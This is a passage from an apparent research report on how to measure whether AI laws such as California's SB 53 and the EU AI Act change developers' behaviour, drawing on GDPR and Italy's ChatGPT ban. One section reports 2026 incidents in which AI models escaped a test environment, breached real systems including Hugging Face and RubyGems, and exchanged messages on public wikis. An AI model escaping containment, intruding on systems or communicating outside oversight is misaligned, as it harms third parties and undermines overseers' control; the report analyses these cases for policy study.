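|---|---|---|
| Training and weights | Hardly | One model serves every market |
| Tests before release | Hardly | The results apply wherever people use the model |
| Safety framework | Hardly | It covers the whole company |
| System card | A little | Anyone can read it, whichever law prompted it |
| Documents for a regulator | Yes | Often confidential, with no equivalent elsewhere |
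| Filters and account rules | Yes | Someone has to test them from both places |
| Release dates, withheld models and features | Yes | Many causes besides AI law |
| Incidents per user | Yes | Use and reporting also differ |

SB 53 mostly concerns the indicators that hardly vary between jurisdictions. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that a large developer's framework must cover models that only its own employees use as well as those it releases. People in Texas can read that framework, or the report on a new model, as easily as people in California. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, counts this as a benefit of the law, because users and regulators overseas will also learn more about frontier models. It also means that s is close to 1, so comparing California with Texas would show almost no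 effect even if SB 53 had greatly changed what developers publish.

The same institute notes that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California. Comparing them with companies based elsewhere means comparing developers, which has its own problems. Whether SB 53 applies to a developer also doesn't depend on where its head office is.

The EU obligations produce some local documents, the frameworks and model reports that developers send to the AI Office. Researchers with access to these files would find many in the EU and none in countries that don't require them, but this difference would only measure how many developers had complied. To learn whether the paperwork made a model safer, researchers would have to examine the model, which is the same in both places.

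Comparing filters is more promising, because a developer can put a stricter filter in front of the same model in one country, or ask users there to prove their age. Researchers could send identical requests from several countries, in the same language and on the same day, and compare how often the model refuses. If the refusal rates match, comparing places won't show whether the law affected refusals. This would be a simple check to run before building a larger study that assumes European users get a different product.

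Incidents per user could differ between countries even with identical models, because filters and the speed of response to incidents may differ. Suppose the rate falls from 6 to 3 per ten million users in the EU and from 6 to 4 in a comparison country. The law's estimated effect is the difference between the two declines, a reduction of 1 per ten million users. This estimate assumes that people in both places use the model for similar things and report problems equally often. Outsiders would also need to get user numbers by country from the developers. The comparison works best for common, local harms such as fraud. For the severe harms that these laws address, the victims may live in a different country from the person misusing the model, so it is unclear which country's rate should include the incident.

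### Models and features that reached Europe late

Release dates are the easiest local indicator to collect, and some gaps between US and EU releases have been long. The dates below come from Euronews (2025).

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads, Meta's social media app | July 2023 | December 2023 | 5 months |
| AI Overviews, Google's search summaries | May 2024 | March 2025 | 10 months |
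| Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI assistant | October 2024 | March–April 2025 | 5–6 months |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | 2–3 months |

All four products reached the EU before the EU obligations began, so their delays could at most show that companies anticipated them. Threads is a social network, not a general-purpose model, so it provides an informal placebo test, meaning the same analysis applied to something the law could not have affected. Its five-month delay shows that companies had other reasons to launch late in Europe.

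According to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, Meta also released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and its chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached Europe 18 months after their US launch.

When a company withholds or delays a product in the EU, it is often hard to tell which law, if any, was responsible. TechRepublic reports that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) mentions Meta's refusal to release an advanced model in the EU as an example of the burden created by a policy environment that the AI Act has shaped. But the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that Meta named the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, when it postponed upgrades to its Llama product in June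 2024.

Taylor Wessing also describes a new ChatGPT feature that OpenAI at first kept from EU users. Press reports linked the delay to the AI Act's ban on systems that infer emotions. That ban covers only workplaces and schools, so the link was doubtful. OpenAI announced the EU release in October 2024, although the ban's wording had not changed. A company's own explanation is useful evidence, but a company lobbying against a law has a reason to blame that law for a delay.

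The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has collected the most systematic data, covering 375 large language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. Euronews (2026) reports that 11% of them, about 41 models, were late or unavailable in the EU. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) gives the UK figure as 7%, about 26 models. GovAI's study attributed most of the regulatory delays to the GDPR and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, though its researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later.

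GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* also found no publicly released model that developers delayed or withheld in either market in the first five months of 2026. The EU obligations already applied by then, so they evidently didn't stop developers from launching in Europe. GovAI suggests that companies had built up their compliance departments and wanted to sell more widely, and that regulators had clarified how privacy law applies to chatbots.

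The most capable models were becoming harder to classify. Developers released several of them, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. US export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw both the widely available Fable and the restricted version of Mythos. A researcher who counted every missing model as an effect of European law would misclassify these cases.

A delay doesn't necessarily improve safety. It reduces Europeans' exposure to a model's risks for a few months, but the model is already in use elsewhere, and some of the harm it can do crosses borders. The developer may spend those months on further safety tests or on paperwork about personal data. European users may meanwhile keep using an older model with weaker safeguards. In TechRepublic's report, civil society groups reply that safety should come before a quick launch, which is a reasonable argument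 for accepting delays but doesn't show that any particular delay made a product safer.

A longer delay can even accompany a smaller safety benefit. Suppose one developer finishes every test that the EU obligations call for before it launches anywhere, while another launches in the United States first and tests for Europe afterwards. The law has made the first developer's model safer for the whole world, with no delay to record. A study that used delays as its safety indicator would therefore find an effect only at the second developer, whose long delay protects only Europeans.

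### What happened when the EU regulated privacy

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, and researchers measuring its effects ran into the same spillover problem, even though they had far more data than anyone has on AI developers. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from a year before that date to six months after it. They counted how many outside domains each site contacted when its homepage loaded, for example to show advertisements or track visitors, and how many of those domains responded with a cookie, a small file that lets a company recognise the same device later.

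The GDPR covers a website if its owner is in the EU or if it serves people there. About 62% of the sites in the sample had both their owner and their audience outside the EU, so the law did not cover them. Peukert and colleagues estimated the sudden change at the date of the law for each group, allowing for the trends before and after.

| Owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains setting cookies |
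|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Non-EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU | Non-EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The sites beyond the law's reach also contacted fewer domains. Using them as the comparison group for the fully European sites, difference-in-differences would give a fall of 7.6 − 2.2 = 5.4 percentage points. That estimate is correct if something else affected every website that month, in which case s is zero. If the outside sites were instead responding to the GDPR, s is 2.2 ÷ 7.6, or about 29%, and the true effect on European sites is 7.6%. The four percentages are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

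Peukert and colleagues therefore looked for other causes, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, which broke in March 2018. They found that requests to Facebook's servers fell much more sharply after the GDPR than after the scandal. They concluded that their estimates were probably close to the law's short-run causal effect, but conceded that the lack of a clear counterfactual made strong claims difficult. Some website owners outside the EU may also have cut back because they weren't sure whether the law covered them. That would still be an effect of the GDPR, but it might fade as the rules became clearer.

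The spillover seems to have faded. By mid-November 2018, sites the law didn't cover were contacting far more outside domains than just before it took effect. Their cookie use also returned to its earlier level for a while, but it stayed lower on the sites the law covered. In October, cookies fell in all four groups, shortly after Apple released a browser that blocked many of them and around the time Firefox did the same. So comparing jurisdictions can give different answers after one, five and six months, even when the law stays the same.

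These results probably understate the problem for AI. A website can show European visitors a different page at little cost, yet almost a third of the effect may still have spread beyond Europe. A developer that wanted a separately trained model for Europe would have to pay for another training run. The less popular websites made most of the changes, with little sign of a fall among the top thousand, so an average over 110,000 websites is a weak guide to how a dozen very large AI developers will behave.

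Smartphone apps were harder still to compare. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store. They write that they would ideally have compared apps made in the EU for Europeans with, say, Asian apps made for Asians, but "the world lacks untreated regions". In the year after the GDPR, 42.1% of the apps by EU developers disappeared from the store. For developers in India, Israel, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Depending on the comparison country, the GDPR would seem to have removed up to an extra 4.4% of European apps or kept up to 7.9% of them in the store.

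Janßen and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the sharp change over time. The number of apps leaving the store jumped from about 100,000 to 600,000 a quarter when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. They concluded that the law had caused about a third of all apps to leave.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, objected that the study had no control condition, left out a key variable and probably overestimated the exits. Google had begun a large clear-out of outdated and low-quality apps at around the same time. Apple's App Store, which the GDPR covers equally, saw no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies and thought these came too early or too late to explain the spike, but they don't discuss the clear-out. The objection looks strong for exits. It is weaker for new apps, because their number fell by about half in both stores,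 which a clear-out by Google can't explain. However, that fall began before the GDPR took effect, so it could reflect either anticipation or a market that was slowing anyway.

Apple's store was a useful check because it sold apps to the same countries as Google's but differed in the clear-out. Comparing a second product under the same law can sometimes reveal a confounder that comparing a second country would not.

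### Why Italy's ChatGPT ban was easier to study

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority suddenly blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban applied only in Italy and lasted about four weeks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses the ban to study how losing the chatbot affected programmers. It covers more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub and compares those in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain, over four working days before the ban and four after it.

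Their main equation extends the two-by-two table to many people and days:

Yᵢₜ = βDᵢₜ + αᵢ + λₜ + γ + σt + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is, for example, whether user i produced any code on day t. D is 1 for Italian users after the ban and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of the ban. αᵢ removes each user's usual level of activity, and λₜ removes whatever was common to all users on a given date. γ accounts for weekly habits, σt accounts for a difference in steady trends between Italy and the comparison countries, and ε is the remaining random variation.

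The ban had no statistically significant effect on output across all users. About 23% of users produced something on an average day, and the estimated effect was an increase of 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of its random uncertainty) of 0.8. This result is consistent with anything from a fall of about 4% in the share of active users to a rise of about 9%. Less experienced users became roughly 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

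Several checks support the comparison:

- Less experienced users in Italy showed no significantly different trend from the others in the days before the ban.
- Placebo tests that pretended the ban had come a week earlier, or in the week before Easter 2022, found mostly small and insignificant effects.
- Dropping any one of the comparison countries left the main results intact.

Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped in Italy after the ban, as did use of the anonymous network Tor. Some Italians therefore kept using ChatGPT, so Kreitmeir and Raschky treat their estimates as a lower bound. This leakage came from people evading the ban, whereas the main worry with AI laws is that the comparison group benefits too. Both kinds of leakage make the two groups more alike and shrink the estimated effect.

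The result was still fragile. An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), used hourly data on about 8,000 professional users and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban. The newer study, with a larger sample and different measures, found no significant overall effect. It has tens of thousands of users but only one country with a ban. If something else unusual happened in Italy that week, it could affect all the Italian users at once, and adding more of them wouldn't average it out.

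Other researchers have used the same ban to study other local outcomes. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) applied difference-in-differences to open-source software developers on GitHub. WashU Olin's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes stock market research that found the gap between the prices buyers offered and sellers would accept widened during the ban. A ban in Italy could plausibly change these outcomes there while leaving France largely unaffected.

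The ban was a good experiment for learning how losing a chatbot affects people, but not for learning how its developer responds to legal pressure. None of these studies measured whether the authority's action made ChatGPT better at protecting privacy, which is the closest parallel to asking whether an AI law improves safety. Italy lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. If OpenAI's response included changes for users everywhere, French users would have benefited too, and a comparison of Italy with France would have missed the improvement.

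### What a comparison of places can still show

Even with spillover, difference-in-differences can put bounds on a law's effect. If parallel trends hold and the spillover share is between 0 and 1, the estimate is a lower bound on the effect in the place with the law. If the indicator also wouldn't have fallen there without the law, its total rise there is an upper bound. Under these assumptions, the law's effect in the invented example is between 3 and 15 points. That range is wide, but it includes the true value of 10 and rules out an effect of zero.

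By the same reasoning, the GDPR's initial effect on fully European websites was between 5.4% and 7.6% of the outside domains they contacted, provided that no other event affected European sites in particular. This range is narrow because most websites beyond the law's reach changed little. When a developer changes a model once for the whole world, the lower bound is zero, and the method can't distinguish a law with a large effect from one with none. A researcher can estimate in advance how informative the method will be by asking how much of the indicator a developer could realistically vary by country.

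Comparing jurisdictions is a good design for questions about local effects, such as whether the EU obligations make Europeans wait longer for new models. The UK would be a sensible comparison because its data protection law still resembles the GDPR but it has no equivalent of the AI Act. A researcher could measure how the share of models that arrive late changed in each market, then subtract the UK change from the EU change. This would remove delays that privacy law causes in both places, as well as delays from any US export controls that affect both equally.

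The GovAI figures show how this could go wrong. Suppose the shares before August 2025 were 11% in the EU and 7% in the UK (these are actually the averages for 2018 to 2026). Both had fallen to zero for publicly released models by early 2026. The estimate would be (0 − 11) − (0 − 7) = −4 percentage points, which would suggest that the EU obligations had prevented delays. A likelier explanation is that delays disappeared in both markets and the EU's share fell further because it started higher, so the two trends could not have been parallel.

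The comparison may become more informative. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission's new enforcement powers include restricting a model's access to the EU market. If the Commission restricted a single model while British users kept access, the change would be sudden and local, much like Italy's, and researchers could measure its effect on misuse, incidents and users' choice of other models in the EU. But if the developer fixed the underlying problem and released the corrected model everywhere, researchers would have to look for the improvement by comparing the model before and after the fix.

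## What can the timing of a law's dates show?

When a developer changes its models or documents for the whole world at once, researchers may only be able to compare it with its own past. But in a plain before-and-after comparison, any improvement that was already under way looks like an effect of the law. Researchers can address this with an interrupted time series, which looks for a break in an indicator's level or trend at a known date. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call it arguably the "next best" approach when researchers can't assign a policy at random.

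Researchers have long used this method to study other laws. *Evaluating the policy of closing bars and restaurants in Cataluña* lists studies of seat belt laws in eight US states, cycle helmet laws in Canada and British limits on the size of paracetamol packs. Each study used about ten years of data.

### A break in the trend

The usual equation is

Y = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D

Y is the indicator at time t, counted here in months from the start of the data. T is the month in which the law takes effect. D is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The other letters are the numbers a researcher estimates:

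- a is the level of the indicator at the start.
- b is its monthly change before the law.
- c is the sudden jump when the law takes effect.
- d is how much the monthly change speeds up or slows down afterwards.

The counterfactual is the old trend, a + b·t, continued past T. The estimated effect in any later month is therefore c + d·(t − T).

Suppose a developer's disclosure score starts at 20 and rises by 0.5 points a month. A law takes effect in month 24, and the score jumps by 3 points, then rises by 0.75 points a month. By month 36 it reaches 44. The old trend would have taken it to 38, so the law's effect after a year is 3 + 0.25 × 12 = 6 points. A researcher who compared the average for the two years before the law with the average for the year after it would find a rise of about 13 points, roughly two-thirds of which would come from the old trend.

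The "− T" in the last term is easy to leave out. Without it, the equation fits the data just as well, but c becomes the gap between the two lines at month 0, long before the law. In the example, c would be 3 − 0.25 × 24 = −3, and a reader might conclude that the law had lowered the score. The tutorial *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) contained an equation that could lead to this kind of misreading, and a *Corrigendum* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2020) replaced it with the version above.

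### What has to be true for the break to mean something

No other event should coincide with the law's date. August 2026 falls far short of this requirement because three legal changes came within a week of each other, shortly after the Hugging Face breach.

The measurement also has to stay the same. The transparency index fails this condition because most of its questions changed in 2025, the year the EU obligations began.

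The method also assumes that developers don't respond before the date. In the example above, suppose that the 3-point jump comes three months early because the developer is preparing for the law. Those three high months then count as part of the period before the law. They make the old trend look steeper than it was, which raises the estimate of what would have happened without the law. As a result, the method estimates a jump of about 1.6 points instead of 3, and an effect after one year of about 3.6 points instead of 6.

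Finally, a researcher needs enough data points before and after the law. The equation has four unknowns, two for the line before the law and two for the change after it, and judging how much the indicator normally varies requires further points. *Impact of China’s zero mark-up drug policy on drug cost* used 50 monthly observations around a single date in September 2017.

Most AI safety indicators have nothing like that. Developers publish system cards when they release models, and they revise their safety frameworks when they choose to. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) dated every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and found 19 revisions with a new version label between October 2024 and July 2026. No developer published one in nine of those 22 months, but six came out from April to June 2026, three of them from Anthropic.

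Scoring the current version every month doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. Monthly scores up to July 2026 would give 32 data points, but they would describe only two documents and one change. Statisticians call this dependence between neighbouring observations autocorrelation, and *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* notes that analysts usually have to adjust for it. Adjusting would correctly make the result less certain, but there would still be only one revision to analyse.

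Even the dates of the revisions are less certain than they look. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text while keeping the same address or version label. Most of the alterations were trivial, but one changed which models Meta's framework covered. That file was labelled February 2025 and had been replaced by late March, so anyone who relied on the label would date the change too early.

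### Signing, start or fines

The two obvious dates for separating "before" from "after" SB 53 are its signing on 29 September 2025 and its start on 1 January 2026. Anthropic published its compliance framework between them, on 19 December. On 30 December, xAI replaced its "Risk Management Framework" with a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence" framework, a name close to the law's own term for the document it requires. An analysis that used 1 January would count both documents as "before", although they are probably among the clearest responses to the law.

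The researcher could instead use the signing date, or leave out the three months between signing and the law taking effect. Leaving them out keeps early responses to the law from distorting the trend before it. This loses little if the changes last, because later versions of the same documents are still in the data.

The best date to use depends on how the law could affect the indicator. A framework takes months to write, so the date of signing is a sensible starting point. Incident reports under SB 53 couldn't begin before 1 January 2026, whatever developers expected. For expensive measures, such as better security for models, the date when the EU can start issuing fines may fit better.

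Lopez Bernal and colleagues say it is essential to propose the shape of the effect (a sudden jump, a gradual change or both) before the analysis, though researchers often don't. When several laws take effect in stages, choosing the date in advance is just as important. A researcher who tries three shapes at each of three dates runs nine tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 37%. These tests would overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

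### What developers left out when they revised their frameworks

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Code of Practice calls for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, and signatories must send each update to the AI Office within five business days. Zhu asked how much of a revision a reader could learn about from the developer's own account.

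The collection holds 43 framework files and nine related documents. Seven of the twelve developers had published at least two versions, and Zhu went through twelve revisions sentence by sentence. Zhu coded 710 commitments, meaning statements in which a developer commits itself to a practice, in words ranging from "must" to "may". For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the new version kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added it, or moved it to another document.

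A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's account of the revision:

- Meta's account announced that the response to a "high" risk rating had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
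- Google DeepMind's account only partly announced a change to the point at which AI-driven research becomes a concern. The old text gave doubled progress as an example, measured against 2020–2024. The new text refers to "historical rates", and the company's post said that it had "sharpened" its definitions.
- OpenAI's twelve-item changelog was silent about a dropped commitment to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models.

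These categories give two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account that Zhu could score. The other four were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them. The eight scored revisions contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 69%. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out, is 30%. The strict rate falls to 49% if a whole section of a framework counts as announced when the account identifies any change in it.

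Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. As a share of all changes, including 173 new commitments, that is about 48%. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others. Without these mixed cases, the 75% becomes 70%.

Weakenings were harder to spot than strengthenings. Under the strict measure, readers could not identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient measure, the figures were nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. Developers mentioned most of the areas where they had loosened their commitments, but they were vague about what they had changed.

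Language models did much of the coding. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 made the first pass, and Zhu checked 244 of the 710 rows individually. The same model then repeated the whole task three times, and Zhu re-examined 249 disputed rows. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. No human coded the documents independently of Zhu, and Anthropic's models coded Anthropic's own frameworks as well as its competitors'.

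The models' codings mostly matched Zhu's on whether a change was material. On whether the developer had announced it, agreement was 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.667. The checks lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but they lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The strict rate seems more stable, although it also depends on how a coder distinguishes a full announcement from a partial one.

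### Before and after SB 53

Zhu also split the eight revisions at 1 January 2026. Under the strict measure, readers couldn't identify 92 of 153 material changes (60%) before that date and 160 of 239 (67%) after it.

| Revision | New version | Material changes | Not fully announced | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | 79 | 44 | 56% |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 42 | 24 | 57% |
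| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | 32 | 24 | 75% |
| **Before SB 53** | | **153** | **92** | **60%** |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | 86 | 58 | 67% |
| Meta | April 2026 | 81 | 54 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | 27 | 13 | 48% |
| Naver | July 2026 | 24 | 17 | 71% |
| **After SB 53** | | **239** | **160** | **67%** |

Zhu draws no causal conclusion about whether SB 53 made developers less open, because the comparison rests on three revisions before the law and five after it. The 392 changes are effectively a smaller sample than they appear, because one team writes each changelog and its choice of detail affects every change in that revision.

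The two groups also contain different companies. Microsoft, Meta and Naver appear only after the law, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Their combined rate was 61% before and 63% after, so most of the seven-point rise comes from the change in which companies were revising.

The split also leaves out five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Zhu treats their rate as zero, and four of the five came out after SB 53 took effect. Leaving them out makes the period after the law look somewhat less open than it was, though these revisions may contain few changes, since the one Zhu traced had only five.

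Moving the date changes the result too. If we split the same revisions at 2 August 2025, when the EU obligations began, the figures are 68 of 121 (56%) before and 184 of 271 (68%) after. The gap grows from 7 to 12 points because one Google DeepMind revision changes groups. Splitting at the signing of SB 53 gives the same groups as splitting at its start, because none of the eight revisions came out between those dates, so these data can't separate a response to the signing from a response to the duty taking effect. They also can't show a response to fines, since the latest revision is from July 2026.

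The study meets one of the conditions that the transparency index fails. Zhu applied the same codebook to old and new versions, so the measurement didn't change at the legal date. The same method would give a more useful comparison if there were more revisions.

Even then, if developers left changes unmentioned at the same rate as before, that would not prove that SB 53 had failed. A developer can comply by explaining why it revised its framework, without listing each change. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each change, and the natural test of such a law would be whether the rate of unmentioned changes falls.

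One entry in the collection does point to a legal cause. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve, but since February 2026 it has promised to do so at least every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft described this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The Code of Practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, and SB 53 also requires a yearly review. The legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise. A study that averaged all changes together or looked only for improvements would miss this case.

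### The security incidents disclosed from July to September 2026

Dates can mislead even when the change is large and obvious. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies in turn disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The EU gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August, partway through these disclosures, so someone who looked only at the legal calendar might conclude that the threat of fines prompted them. Most of the dates below come from Willison (2026), a software developer's running list of these cases, and from the companies' own posts.

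| Made public | Incident | When it happened | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI model that escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub | Not stated | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI models' breach of Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI |
| 30 July | Three incidents with Anthropic models | April at the earliest | Anthropic |
| 4 August | Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | The institute |
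| 5 August | Meta model's breach of another company | Not stated | The press, then Meta |
| By 5 August | OpenAI models in an outside firm's tests | Not stated | OpenAI |
| September | OpenAI agents exchanging messages on public wikis | From May | Outside researchers |
| September | Fourth incident with an Anthropic model | January | Anthropic |
| September | OpenAI agents' attack on RubyGems, a software library | May | Outside researchers |
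| 18 September | Google model's breach of three companies | May | The press, then Google |

Every incident with a known date happened before 2 August. Fines can't have caused or prevented these incidents, though they could have affected whether and when a company disclosed them. A chart by date of disclosure would show the cases clustered from late July to September, while a chart by date of occurrence would spread them from January to July.

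The disclosures also began before fines became possible, so the arrival of that date cannot have triggered the first of them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the GitHub incident one day before it described the Hugging Face breach, so it had disclosed both cases almost two weeks before the date. OpenAI could have acted in anticipation of the fines. But Hugging Face had already announced the breach, and OpenAI said it shared its findings early to help defenders understand what models can now do.

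Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began a review on 23 July in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) and Fortune (2026) report the same order of events. Anthropic found three incidents within a day. All three occurred in tests built by Irregular, an outside security firm, where a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Neither company had known about it, and Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July.

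*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular then notified the other companies in late July. The same misconfiguration caused Google's incidents, one of OpenAI's further cases, and Meta's breach, which was announced on 5 August according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The four companies' disclosures therefore stem partly from one supplier's misconfiguration, which Anthropic found because of OpenAI's post. They are closer to a single observation than to four independent responses to a law.

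This chain explains why the information became available when it did, but not why the companies published it. The fines could still have influenced that decision. Four explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Fear of EU fines | Faster disclosure once fines were possible, more confidential reports to the AI Office, and little change at organisations the Act doesn't cover |
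| Scrutiny after the first case | Disclosures that follow news reports and questions, whatever the legal date |
| Wider internal reviews | More old incidents coming to light as companies search more records |
| More capable agents | More incidents by date of occurrence, for the same amount of testing and searching |

So far, disclosure times don't suggest that the fines made companies disclose faster. Anthropic published its findings six days after identifying the incidents, before 2 August. Google took about seven weeks, nearly all of them after that date. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt that the incidents did not require public disclosure, and it confirmed them once the Wall Street Journal had the story. Two companies are too few to settle whether the fines had an effect, but if they had sped up disclosure,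 we would expect the slower disclosure to come before 2 August and the faster one after.

The fines might also change behavior that the public can't see. A company that feared a fine could file the incident report that the EU obligations call for without publishing anything. Only the AI Office could check whether such reports increased in August.

Scrutiny fits the later cases better. Outside researchers uncovered the messages on the wikis and the attack on RubyGems, and reporters knew of the Meta and Google cases before the companies disclosed them. Politicians were also paying attention, and a 7 August letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations. By then, Google was one of the few large developers that had not disclosed a case, which may have made reporters more likely to ask.

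Searching more records raised the count of incidents at Anthropic. The first review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some others that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found the fourth incident among those missed runs, seven months after it happened. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. A researcher could account for differences in search effort by applying the same search to each month's records and dividing the number of incidents by the number of test runs.

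Such a rate would also help test whether more capable agents were responsible. Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, and the earliest incident it has found is from January 2026. We would expect this gap if older models had lacked the skill to break into real systems, but also if Anthropic ran many more tests in 2026 or if the misconfiguration was recent.

Public databases can also introduce errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that appears to list the Meta case twice, in OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) and OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026). One entry records no damage, while the other classifies the event as harm to property. A researcher counting that week's entries would count the incident twice, and a count of harmful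 incidents would depend on which entry the researcher kept.

### Placebo dates and comparison series

A placebo date is a pretend legal date, such as the one set a week before the actual ban in the study of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Suppose a disclosure score jumps by 3 points when a law takes effect. If the score also jumps by 3 points or more at four of ten placebo dates from earlier years, the jump at the real date is not unusual. If it doesn't jump that much at any of them, ordinary variation is a less likely explanation, though another event on the real date could still have caused the jump.

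The data for a placebo test should end before developers could have responded to the law. For SB 53, a pretend date in November 2025 would be a poor choice because a break there might be a response to the signing. Short series also limit the test, since three framework revisions before the law leave almost nowhere to put a pretend date.

For the security incidents, we can compare the real date, 2 August, with an earlier one. The table has three disclosures in the two weeks before that date and three in the two weeks starting on it, so there is no jump. If we use 20 July instead, the count rises from none to three, excluding Hugging Face's own announcement, which did not yet name OpenAI. The increase therefore coincides with the first cases rather than the fines. Because we chose 20 July after seeing the data, this comparison can cast doubt on the fines as the cause but can't prove that the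 first cases prompted the rest.

A comparison series is a second indicator that is affected by the same outside events as the main indicator but not by the law. The researcher subtracts it from the main indicator month by month and looks for a break in the difference. This is difference-in-differences with an allowance for trends, and it relies on the same assumption that the law does not affect the comparison series.

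The UK AI Security Institute gives a rough example, because it is a government body that tests other companies' models and the EU's fines for model providers don't apply to it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the Institute's disclosure to 4 August, one week after the tests ended and within days of Meta's. That suggests something other than fines was encouraging openness that week. But a public institute may have been more willing than a company to report its own mistakes anyway, and one disclosure is too few to establish a pattern.

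For framework revisions, one could use the same developers' privacy policies as a comparison. SB 53 doesn't govern how a company explains changes to its privacy policy, but a new legal team or a general turn towards secrecy would probably affect both documents. If unexplained changes increased equally in both, SB 53 would be an unlikely cause. Zhu cites an earlier project that collected more than a million archived privacy policies, so similar material exists.

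Comparing safety frameworks with privacy policies would not rule out every other explanation for a change, because a more dangerous model or pressure from a rival could lead a company to rewrite only its safety framework. Accounting for those influences requires a comparison with developers that build similar models and face similar competition but are not bound by the law.

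## Can developers under a law be compared with those outside it?

Developers outside these laws are hard to find. A company that can build a frontier model usually wants to sell it in Europe, and is often large enough for SB 53 to cover it too. Researchers therefore mostly have to compare developers that have heavier duties with those that have lighter ones, or developers that meet the same duties in different ways.

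| Groups | Legal difference | Other likely differences |
|---|---|---|
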